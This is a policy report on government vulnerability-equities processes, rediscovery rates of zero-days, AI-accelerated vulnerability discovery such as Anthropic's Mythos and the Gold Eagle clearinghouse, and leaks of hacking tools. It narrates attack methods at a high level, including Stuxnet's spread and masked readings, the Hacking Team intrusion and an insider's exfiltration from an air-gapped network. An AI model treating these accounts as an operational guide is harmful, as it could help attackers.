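When the United States published its charter, Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) urged other countries to follow in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*. Britain did so a year later. Like the American board, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, starts from the position that it should report a flaw. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each case and passes disagreements to an Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps defend British networks. The hardest cases can go to the foreign secretary. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year.

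The British process is more internal than the American one, where Commerce or Treasury can vote against the intelligence agencies. GCHQ wants the flaws and also runs the process for disclosing them, although the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees it from outside. GCHQ need not review a flaw that a partner country has already considered and shared, or one in a product that its maker no longer supports. The case for the second exemption is that nobody would write a patch, but users who knew about the flaw could stop using the product.

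China has a reporting rule but no published procedure for weighing interests. Since September 2021, makers of software and network equipment have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rule only encourages independent researchers to report, although *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes the duty as covering every flaw that anyone discovers. The rule also forbids anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker.

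The authorities expect more than the rules strictly require. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the government promptly.

The rule gives the state early knowledge of flaws, but it also requires makers to fix them, so a reported flaw does not automatically stay secret and exploitable forever. If phones take months to receive a patch, as in the Dolby case, an agency that learns of a flaw on the second day has months to use it. Separately, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, runs a vulnerability database and rewards contributors with money, honours and better access to government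 contracts.

Recorded Future concludes that China is probably building one of the world's largest stockpiles. Its evidence is suggestive but indirect. Chinese organisations are publishing fewer vulnerabilities even as the state's research network grows, and hacking competitions have become more secretive. The company also cites a fall in Chinese groups' known use of zero-days, from twelve in 2023 to five in 2024, but it counted ten in only part of 2025. These figures include only attacks that someone detected and traced to China.

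### The case for keeping flaws, and the replies

Governments keep flaws mainly for intelligence. A foreign official's encrypted messages are unreadable in transit, so an agency that wants them has to get into the phone. Rob Joyce, the official who presented the 2017 charter, argued in a White House post that the government needs "some select capability" against very capable opponents whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered. Reporting can also expose past operations, because once a maker describes a flaw, targets can search old records for signs that someone used it against them.

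Joyce himself gave part of the reply in a 2016 talk, when he led the NSA's hacking unit. He said that government hackers rely on zero-days less than people think, because stolen passwords and unpatched systems are easier and less risky to use. An agency can also keep using a flaw for a while after reporting it, since many targets update slowly. Both points apply better to company networks than to a careful official with a fully updated phone, which a zero-day may be the only way to hack remotely. This supports keeping a few flaws for use against particular people, but not a large general reserve.

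The best-known military example is Stuxnet, a self-copying program that damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Researchers and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet was designed to travel on USB drives. It used four Windows zero-days to spread and take control of computers, then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Supporters compare this with the likely alternative, an air strike that could have killed people and started a war.

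Critics reply that the gain was temporary and the secret did not last. Obama administration officials thought the operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but outside experts doubted this because Iran replaced the machines and its enrichment recovered. Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz, and the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010. Researchers published how the program worked, so other attackers could study it. Throughout the operation, everyone who used the affected versions of Windows was exposed to the same flaws. Whether the delay justified these risks depends largely on whether an air strike would otherwise have happened, which nobody can establish.

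Police argue that encryption is closing off evidence they could once collect with a wiretap warrant, so some governments have proposed that companies build in access for police. Bellovin, Blaze, Clark and Landau, in *Lawful Hacking* (2014), argue that this would make everyone less safe, because criminals and foreign spies could use the same access. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used a phone network's wiretapping functions to spy on the prime minister and about a hundred others. *Lawful Hacking* recommends that police with a warrant use the accidental flaws already in phones and computers, instead of requiring companies to add new ones.

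Under this argument, police would report a flaw to the maker as soon as they find or buy it, with few exceptions, although people sometimes cite it in favour of stockpiles. On this view, police would still have enough time to use the flaw before the target installs a patch. They would then need a steady supply of new flaws, and would also be paying to find problems that makers could fix. Sellers' contracts often forbid disclosure, but the main difficulty is cost. As the previous section described, buyers pay for an exploit in instalments because they expect it to last, and a police force that reported everything would get much less use from each purchase. Faster patching would shorten that use further, and forces that cannot afford the tools might go back to asking for built-in access.

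NSA and Cyber Command officials warned in 2014 that giving up undisclosed flaws would amount to "unilateral disarmament", David Sanger reported in the New York Times. They argued that China and Russia would keep theirs, while the United States would lose a means of spying and retaliation.

The comparison with disarmament is only partly right. Dismantling a missile leaves a rival's missiles intact, but reporting a flaw also takes it away from any rival that holds it. How much this matters depends on rediscovery, meaning how often rivals find the same flaws. If they usually find different ones, the United States loses an exploit by reporting and barely weakens China, as the officials feared. If they often find the same ones, keeping a flaw leaves Americans open to an attack that their government could have stopped. The comparison also fits only a proposal to report every flaw. The charter allows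 exceptions, and if the 90% figure is even roughly accurate, the United States has reported most of the flaws it reviewed and still kept a capable hacking force.

### Flaws found by AI

The equities process depends on new flaws arriving slowly enough for officials from ten departments to discuss each one. Project Glasswing, a coalition that the AI developer Anthropic launched with large technology companies, identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in its first month, according to *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD. If 1% of that number reached the board, it would have 100 cases in a month, compared with 39 disclosures in all of 2023.

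Software makers are having trouble keeping up too. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had formally reported 530 serious flaws found by its model Claude Mythos, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure advocates disclose.io. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Reporting a flaw therefore protects users more slowly than it used to, because the report may wait in a queue.

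President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 deals mostly with this backlog. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and banking. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate searches, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. The White House (2026) announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving vulnerabilities.

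Gold Eagle is based at the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. Government and industry engineers check and rank incoming flaws, and officials plan to use Mythos to look for more, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Participation is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything.

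*Policy Pulse* criticized the order in June for not specifying how AI-discovered flaws would reach defenders. The government has since provided a route. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that Gold Eagle passes flaws to makers through VINCE, a platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. The order itself sets no deadline for telling a maker about a flaw or publishing it.

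*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' view that the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. That law was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and a senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. FDD warns that collecting unpatched flaws from many companies makes Gold Eagle an attractive target. Someone who broke in could steal at once what a broker would need years to buy.

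The order does not mention the equities process or change its rules. Under the existing charter, a flaw that an NSA analyst finds with an AI model should go to the board like any other new discovery. According to an Axios report relayed by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the NSA already uses one such model, Mythos Preview, though that could be for defence as well as spying. The order may give the agency access to more, because it invites developers to let the government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA could then find flaws before the companies that would patch them have the same tool.

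That early access comes with nondisclosure terms. They are presumably meant to protect the developer's model and not the flaws it finds in other companies' software, but the order does not specify this, and the equities process already exempts some flaws that agencies hold under nondisclosure agreements. The order also gives the NSA a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse but does not specify whether NSA hackers may see or use a submitted flaw before the software's maker has patched it. China's reporting rule raises the same worry. American companies can choose not to take part, and an explicit ban on using flaws before they are patched would give them less reason to stay away.

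In September 2026 Healey and Daniel argued that the coming flood of AI-discovered vulnerabilities "demands changes" to how the United States decides which ones to keep. AI could make that decision easier by strengthening the case for reporting. An agency that can find a replacement in days loses less by reporting any particular flaw, and if rivals have similar models, it has more reason to expect them to find the same one. But an agency might instead keep many more flaws because each would stay useful for less time. The charter's annual review would then be far too slow, because a flaw could reach several other attackers before the board looked at it again.

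## How long a secret flaw stays secret

A government that keeps a flaw secret is betting that no criminal or other spy agency will find it. If one does, users are exposed to that attacker too, because the government didn't report the flaw. A flaw can go unnoticed for years and then be found by two parties within days of each other, as Heartbleed was by a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon.

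Until 2017 the American equities board had little published data from which to judge how likely rediscovery was.

### Two studies from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. They searched public records to see whether anyone else had found and disclosed the flaws behind these exploits. About 40% had become public over the period the data cover, 2002 to 2016.

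Estimates of how long the secrets lasted are based on the 127 exploits with suitable dates. Half were public after about five years. A quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average was 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. This average is partly extrapolated because many of the exploits were still secret when the data ended.

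Ablon and Bogart also imagined an organisation that checks its stockpile once a year and throws out any flaws that have become public. It would discard 5.76% in the median year, or 0.87% each time if it checked every 90 days.

The study's yearly loss figure of 5.76% makes secrets look safer than its survival data do. At that rate, a stockpile would take almost twelve years to shrink by half, but half of these exploits were public in about five, which implies a loss of about 13% a year. One likely reason for the gap is that the yearly figure is a median, which gives little weight to the worst years, and losses varied widely from year to year. Another likely reason is that the yearly calculation kept exploits of unknown status in the stockpile, whereas the survival analysis left them out.

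In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used software makers' bug records to count the serious flaws that at least two separate parties had reported. They found 340 out of 2,679, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that sample had just 57 flaws, and the project's records list a single finder even for Heartbleed.

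Those are corrected figures from October 2017. In the first version, from that July, Herr and colleagues reported a rate of 19.6% for 2016. They later found that for some of the Chrome duplicates, Google's automated testing system or a single person had reported the same flaw twice.

The 12.7% is not quite a yearly rate, because a second finder has little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. The count for each flaw effectively stops then, sometimes after only a few days. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, and a longer wait before the patch would probably have produced more. Other errors push the figure up. Researchers watch where their colleagues are finding flaws and look there too, so some of the duplicates were not independent, and people seeking bug bounties sometimes submit one flaw under several names.

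The results differ mainly because the two studies looked at different flaws. Skilled developers had picked the flaws in the RAND study for use in attacks, and about 60% were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied open-source products that many people examine, and included flaws that would be hard to exploit. Figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, suggest that the kind of flaw matters. Customers received duplicate reports for 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those in the next tier.

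The gap is widest over about three months, the length of Project Zero's usual deadline. RAND's rate for that period is below 1%, while Android's is 20.2%. A finder who quietly waits for a patch takes little risk if the RAND figure is typical, but if the Android figure is, someone else will know about one flaw in five before the deadline.

Neither study measures how often a hostile party finds a flaw and keeps quiet about it, which is what an equities board would most like to know. Ablon and Bogart treated a flaw as secret until someone disclosed it, and Herr and colleagues counted only people who reported what they found, so both studies probably understate rediscovery. Herr and colleagues mention five serious NSA flaws from the Shadow Brokers leak, one of which had already turned up in attacks and been patched. They warn against reading much into that 20% rate, because nobody outside the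 agency knows what share of its stockpile leaked.

### From a yearly rate to a stockpile

Suppose that each year there is a chance *r* that someone else finds a given flaw. The flaw stays secret only if nobody else finds it in any year, so the share of flaws still secret after *t* years is (1 − r)^t. At 5.7% a year, for example, about 75% are still secret after five years (0.943⁵).

| Yearly rate of rediscovery | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
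|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median year) | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 13% (implied by RAND's survival data) | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 20% (close to the Android rate) | 80% | 33% | 11% |

A single flaw may well stay secret for years even at the higher rates, but a whole stockpile almost certainly won't. If a government holds 50 flaws, which would fit Healey's estimate of "dozens" for the NSA, the chance that all of them stay secret for a year at the lowest rate (5.7%) is 0.943⁵⁰, or about 5%. The government should expect others to rediscover about three of them that year, or six or seven at the 13% rate. Officials may not learn which ones until someone uses or reports them.

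The formula assumes that every flaw is equally likely to be found in every year. In practice, people find the easy ones first. A quarter of the RAND exploits became public within a year and a half. At a constant rate with the same 6.9-year average, that would have taken about two years. A flaw that has stayed secret for ten years is therefore probably less likely to be found soon than a new one, as long as people keep searching in the same way.

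The stockpile calculation also assumes that finding one flaw has no effect on the others. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that one discovery leads to more, and one compared this to children's soccer, where everyone runs after the ball. A published flaw draws researchers to the same piece of code, where they find other flaws, so losses tend to come in bunches. In the extreme case, if all 50 flaws were in one component and became known together, the government would have only a 5.7% chance of losing any in a given year, but it would then lose all 50.

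### Many searchers with the same tools

Both studies date from a period when researchers each searched for flaws with their own mix of skill, habit and automated testing. The rates they reported are now a poor guide, because thousands of people can run similar AI models on the same popular software.

The models also find flaws that earlier searches missed. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, an account by the people who ran the search, describes one that had been in OpenSSL since 2009. It survived for more than fifteen years, despite the attention OpenSSL received after Heartbleed. A flaw's long record of secrecy is therefore weaker evidence that it will stay secret than the older data suggest.

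Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tracked the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations. In April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model, the number was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. Epoch AI cautions that some of the increase may reflect spending on the search as well as a better model. Either way, more of the code is being examined closely, so the cause makes little difference to someone holding a secret flaw.

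Maintainers of open-source software report that people are finding the same flaws, which a rise in discoveries alone wouldn't prove. Willison (2026) quotes a message from Willy Tarreau about the list that receives private security reports on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Reports had grown from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and most were now correct. The list was also getting duplicates every day, which Tarreau said had "never happened before".

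At the end of April, Greg KH, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, Douglas Bagnall wrote in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs at Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were being reported more than once. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the duplicates on people running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. The kernel's rules now require people to report AI-found bugs publicly, because reporting them privately is unlikely to keep them secret.

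Bagnall's estimate of a third is well above the 12.7% found in 2017, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. His is one developer's impression of one project, and it covers bugs of every severity. Bugcrowd's figures suggest that people rediscover less severe bugs more often than the worst ones. The speed of rediscovery is perhaps better evidence of a change. Only 6.9% of the Chrome flaws in the older study had a second finder within a month, whereas the Linux maintainers now see duplicates within days.

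No one seems to have measured a new yearly rediscovery rate. If a third of secret flaws were rediscovered each year, 13% of a stockpile would still be secret after five years. If a third were rediscovered every three months, 20% would still be secret after one year.

### The half-day

Exploit sellers are already thinking about shorter lives for their products. In August, *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposed the term "half-day" for an exploit of a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, in software that AI models search heavily. Such an exploit is technically a zero-day, but d'Antoine, who heads the offensive security firm Margin Research, says buyers should assume that others will soon find the flaw or already have.

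A half-day is briefly worth as much as any other zero-day, so sellers have to build it quickly and customers have to use it quickly. Customers are also more likely to buy an exploit that they or a rival already have. If the researcher found the flaw with another company's AI model, that company might learn of it too. D'Antoine expects these pressures to end the business of the lone hacker who spends months perfecting one exploit for a large payment. Where buyers pay in instalments, an early patch would also cut off more of the seller's income.

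The effect on ordinary users is less clear. They would be exposed to each flaw for less time if whoever finds it next reports it and the patch reaches them. But a government that expects to lose an exploit within weeks has less reason to save it for a few important targets, and may use it on many people while it still works.

D'Antoine does not measure how long half-days last. Her main evidence is the steep rise in published vulnerabilities, and she acknowledges that many of them would not make useful exploits. The idea also applies only to software that the models search heavily. A flaw in an obscure industrial controller may stay secret as long as it would have ten years ago.

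### Whether flaws are too numerous to collide

Defenders of stockpiling sometimes argue that software has so many flaws that two searchers will seldom find the same one. If so, keeping a flaw secret adds little danger, and reporting it barely helps, because attackers could use another. Experts have long disagreed about how common flaws are. Ablon and Bogart cite Bruce Schneier, who thought they were plentiful, and Dan Geer, who thought them scarce enough for the US government to buy up the market. Ablon and Bogart's own low yearly rate of rediscovery fits either view, because people might rarely find the same flaw if there are very many, or if each is very hard to find.

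A secret flaw may not stay secret even in a product with many flaws. Suppose a product has 10,000 flaws and each searcher finds 100 of them at random. Any one searcher has only a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, but with 50 searchers the chance that at least one finds it is about 39%. Searchers also don't choose at random. If their tools all lead them to the same 500 flaws, each searcher has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw in that group, no matter how many other flaws the product has. The daily duplicates on the Linux list suggest that AI models concentrate on certain flaws, even in a very large program.

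Some programs may also have few flaws left that current tools can find. Curl, a data-transfer program, is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview examined it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl may have few serious flaws left, or the models may all miss the same flaws, which a different method could still find.

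The argument is stronger for large products that keep changing. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the hacking contest paid $908,750 for 39 unique zero-days in its first two days. On the third day, a contestant broke into Red Hat Linux with two flaws, one of which was already known. Experts can evidently still find plenty of flaws that nobody has reported, though they sometimes find ones that others already know about.

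AI searches also still miss flaws. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which Eddie Zhang had AI systems look for a flaw in phpIPAM, a tool for managing network addresses, before anything about the flaw was public. One autonomous system ran for almost twelve hours without finding it. Leading models found it only on some attempts. A model running on local hardware found it every time, using a much simpler setup that made it go through the code file by file. If more searchers adopt that approach, they will probably find the same flaws more often, because they will no longer depend on where a model happens to look.

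## How secret tools leave their owners

Someone who rediscovers a flaw takes nothing from the party that found it first. But a government or company can also lose the tool itself, with its working code and often much of the collection it belongs to. Outsiders have stolen tools and published them, and employees have copied and sold them. Targets also seem to have recovered tools that a government used against them, and then used them on others. A precaution against one kind of loss may not prevent another. For example, vetting staff will not stop a target from recording an attack, and an employee can still copy tools onto a portable drive from a network that is disconnected from the internet.

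### Theft and publication

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools from the "Equation Group", the security industry's name for what most researchers believe is the NSA's hacking unit. They immediately published some of the tools, including exploits for Cisco and Fortinet equipment. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study of a related case for the security company Check Point, gives the dates of later events. On January 8, 2017 the group posted a list of files showing that it also had the agency's Windows tools. Microsoft cancelled its February security update and fixed a first round of critical flaws on March 14. The Shadow Brokers published the Windows tools on April 14.

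The order of events suggests that the NSA warned Microsoft, as newspapers later reported. Anyone who installed the March update promptly was protected a month before the exploits were published. Many had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry ransomware spread using EternalBlue, one of those exploits. The warning may have come late. Seven months passed between the first release and the March fixes, and the agency has never said publicly when it realised that it had lost the Windows tools too.

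How the Shadow Brokers got the files is still unknown. In September 2016 Reuters, in a story carried by Fortune (2016), cited four people with direct knowledge of the investigation who said investigators were focusing on a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. The Windows tools appeared later, and the group may have obtained those some other way. More than a year after the Reuters story, officials did not know whether the agency had suffered a hack, an insider's leak or both, according to GigaLaw's *NSA Still Evaluating Impact of Hacking by 'Shadow Brokers'* (2017).

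One suspect in the Shadow Brokers' leak of hacking tools was Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who hoarded secret files at home. SecurityWeek reported that the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in custody, and that prosecutors charged him only with keeping the files. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, thought the leaked files could still have come from Martin, even though someone else must have published them. As of May 2026, nobody had faced charges over the leak, according to *Ghost hackers* (2026).

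Hacking Team's loss is better understood. On July 5, 2015, someone posted about 400 gigabytes of the Italian company's files, including the source code of its spyware and several exploits for unpatched flaws. A hacker using the name Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility and later described entering the company's internal systems through a previously unknown flaw in a network device, then finding an administrator's password in poorly protected backups. Italian investigators never identified the hacker.

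Criminals were using one of the exploits within about two days of the leak. It attacked Adobe Flash Player, then a common browser add-on, and came with notes explaining how it worked. By July 7, sellers had added it to several exploit kits, which criminals rent to infect visitors to compromised websites. Adobe released a patch on July 8 and fixed two more Flash flaws from the same files the following week. Hacking Team asked customers to suspend their operations and acknowledged that it could no longer control who used its software.

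The leak did at least make the flaws public. Adobe had not known about the first one while Hacking Team held the exploit, but fixed it within three days of the leak. A thief who had copied the same files and kept quiet could have used them for much longer.

### Insiders

Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who helped write the agency's hacking tools, stole a large part of its collection. He had fallen out with a colleague and with managers, who took away some of his administrator rights. In April 2016 he used access he had kept to copy backups of his group's development system, then deleted records of what he had done. WikiLeaks began publishing the material, which it called Vault 7, on March 7, 2017.

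An internal CIA review, parts of which Senator Wyden released in 2020, found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the system had no effective controls on removable drives. The agency could not determine how much had been stolen, and its estimates ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. It learned of the theft only from WikiLeaks, almost a year later. The reviewers acknowledged that if a foreign state had taken the files and published nothing, the CIA might still not have known.

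WikiLeaks initially held back most of the working code, so criminals could do less with Vault 7 than with the Shadow Brokers' files. Cisco found a flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches by reading the documents. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse material.

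Peter Williams stole code from his employer, Trenchant, and sold it to a Russian buyer, Operation Zero. Trenchant is the part of the American contractor L3Harris that makes exploits, which it sells to the United States and a few allies. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant. The company kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but he had full access to it. He copied files to a portable drive in Washington and Sydney, removed details that pointed to himself or the company, and sent the files to Operation Zero under the name John Taylor, according to *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025), which draws on the facts Williams admitted in court.

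The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), covers seven thefts between April 2022 and June 2025 and an eighth between June and August 2025. Each theft involved a component of an exploit or hacking tool, and each component had its own sales contract. The terms resembled those of legal sales, with payment in instalments. Williams agreed to sell the first component for about $240,000, another for $2 million in December 2023 and the last for $500,000. In one contract he also promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

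In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the inquiry into the leak. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had connected an isolated device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer whom the company suspected of stealing Chrome exploits, and the company later fired the developer. The developer told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's thefts.

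Williams delivered the eighth component in June 2025, days before the FBI interviewed him. In the interview, he suggested that the most likely thief was someone with access to the network who had copied the code to a portable device. On August 6, agents confronted him with his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

Williams noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, and he made at least one more sale afterwards. The US Treasury found, in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it did not identify. The Department of Justice said in October 2025 that the exploits "were likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims". Williams's lawyer replied that he had sold only the tools he thought least likely to cause harm. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because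 prosecutors have not revealed which products the exploits attacked and the court discussed the damage in a closed session.

On February 24, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) lists four people and three companies that the Treasury sanctioned the same day, including Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and a Dubai company he controlled. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says the Dubai company was probably meant in part to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes another person on the list, Oleg Kucherov, as a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang. That links the broker to organised crime, but it does not prove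 that criminals received the Trenchant tools. The sanctions cannot recover the code, but they block the listed parties' American assets and generally forbid Americans to deal with them.

Reports of the case give different sums because they measure different things. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which Williams received $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice. The $35 million figure refers to his employer's loss. It came from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much, and prosecutors then used it as the loss from the whole theft. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that the court eventually ordered him to pay the two companies $10 million, in addition to the $1.3 million in restitution he already owed. Even if the loss was only $10 million, the owners lost over seven times what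 Williams received. A high market price therefore does little to protect a tool once an insider is willing to sell it for much less.

### Tools recovered by their targets

A target that has recorded its network traffic can find an exploit sent over the network, work out which flaw it uses and write its own version. A tool that runs as a file may leave the program itself on the target's computer. The attacker can encrypt or delete parts of a tool, but cannot use it without sending something to the target.

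Symantec's 2019 report *Buckeye* describes a probable example involving a hacking group of the same name, which other researchers link to China. On March 31, 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, the group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program that gives an attacker lasting access to a computer. An hour later it attacked a school or university in Belgium. To install DoublePulsar, Buckeye had built its own exploit tool using two Windows zero-days. Two of the NSA exploits that the Shadow Brokers later published relied on one of these flaws, and Buckeye had apparently found the other itself.

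Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the NSA's technology. It thought Buckeye might have rebuilt it from recorded network traffic, possibly after watching an Equation Group attack. It considered theft from an unsecured server or a leak by a rogue insider less likely. Buckeye's DoublePulsar differed from the published version, and Buckeye never used the NSA's control software for running such tools, so it probably had only part of the collection.

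Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News that it was surprising Buckeye had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing". Agencies that keep a flaw are supposed to consider whether they would notice such reuse. Microsoft did not patch the shared flaw until March 2017, almost a year after Buckeye's first known attack. The NSA may have noticed privately, but if so it did not get the flaw fixed any sooner.

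The evidence of copying is stronger for an exploit that Check Point calls Jian, which the Chinese group APT31 used. Jian gives an attacker who is already on a Windows computer full control of it. Check Point's Itkin and Cohen found that Jian was a copy of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit that existed by 2013. APT31 appears to have copied it in 2014 and was using it by 2015. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017 after the defence contractor Lockheed Martin caught the exploit and reported it. Lockheed Martin's role suggests that the target was American.

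Several mistakes in the copy point to its origin. Jian includes code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code makes sense in the NSA's version, which shared a module with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. A label in Jian also describes the flaw as an overflow, which is a different kind of error, so the people who adapted the exploit seem not to have fully understood it. The 2014 date comes from a timestamp inside the program, which a programmer could have faked, though there was no obvious reason to.

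Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the actual exploit files, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions. APT31 could have captured them during an NSA attack on a Chinese target or on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching. It could also have broken into the NSA's own attack infrastructure, which would make this a theft by outsiders rather than a capture in use.

Researchers could recognise both copies only because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals. Without EpMe for comparison, Jian would still look like APT31's own discovery. Some apparent rediscoveries may therefore be copies.

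### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Every organisation that receives a copy of an exploit can lose control of it, so each additional holder raises the risk. If each of *n* independent holders has a chance *p* of losing control of its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The 2% in the table is an assumption chosen to show the effect, not an estimate.

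| Holders | Chance of at least one loss in a year, if each holder's risk is 2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

If each of twenty holders independently has a 2% chance per year of letting an exploit escape, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over five years, it rises to about 87%. Each holder can therefore honestly describe its own risk as small even though the exploit is likely to escape.

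It is also hard to know how many parties hold an exploit. Trenchant's customers are agencies in five countries, so an exploit sold to one agency in each would have six holders, including Trenchant. Williams's sales added Operation Zero, at least one of its customers and possibly the South Korean broker, none of whom Trenchant had chosen.

Real holders aren't fully independent, so losses can cluster, as rediscoveries do, if several holders rely on the same contractor or make the same security mistake. The formula also leaves out how often each holder uses the exploit. If each attack has a 0.1% chance of letting the target recover the tool, 200 attacks carry a risk of about 18%. An agency that saves an exploit for a few targets therefore runs less risk than a police force that uses it every week.

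Reducing the number of holders would help, but governments have reasons not to. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, argues that the NSA and the FBI use exploits too differently to share them easily. The NSA wants to protect its access for years, while the FBI may have to defend its methods in court. Smaller agencies cannot build their own tools. Uren therefore expects governments to tighten security checks on contractors' staff rather than stop using contractors. He also says intelligence agencies are arguably less likely to leak than private firms, which may be true, although two of the largest known losses were of NSA and CIA tools.

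### Known and unknown losses

Defenders of secrecy can point out that known leaks are few compared with the number of exploits that governments, brokers and vendors have held over two decades. Most exploits seem never to have been stolen while they were still useful. Famous cases may also exaggerate the danger, because tools that never leak get little coverage.

Counting incidents understates how many tools were lost. The thefts from the CIA and Hacking Team each exposed much of a collection at once, so the risk to any one exploit depends heavily on what else its owner stores with it. Comparing a handful of incidents with thousands of exploits makes storing them secretly look safer than it is. Losses per holder per year would be a better measure.

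Nobody can calculate that rate, because the numbers of losses and holders are both secret. Owners have no reason to announce a theft, and often do not know about it. Williams had been selling for two and a half years before the FBI alerted Trenchant, which it did because a foreign broker had the code. If Operation Zero had kept the tools to itself, Trenchant might not have found out.

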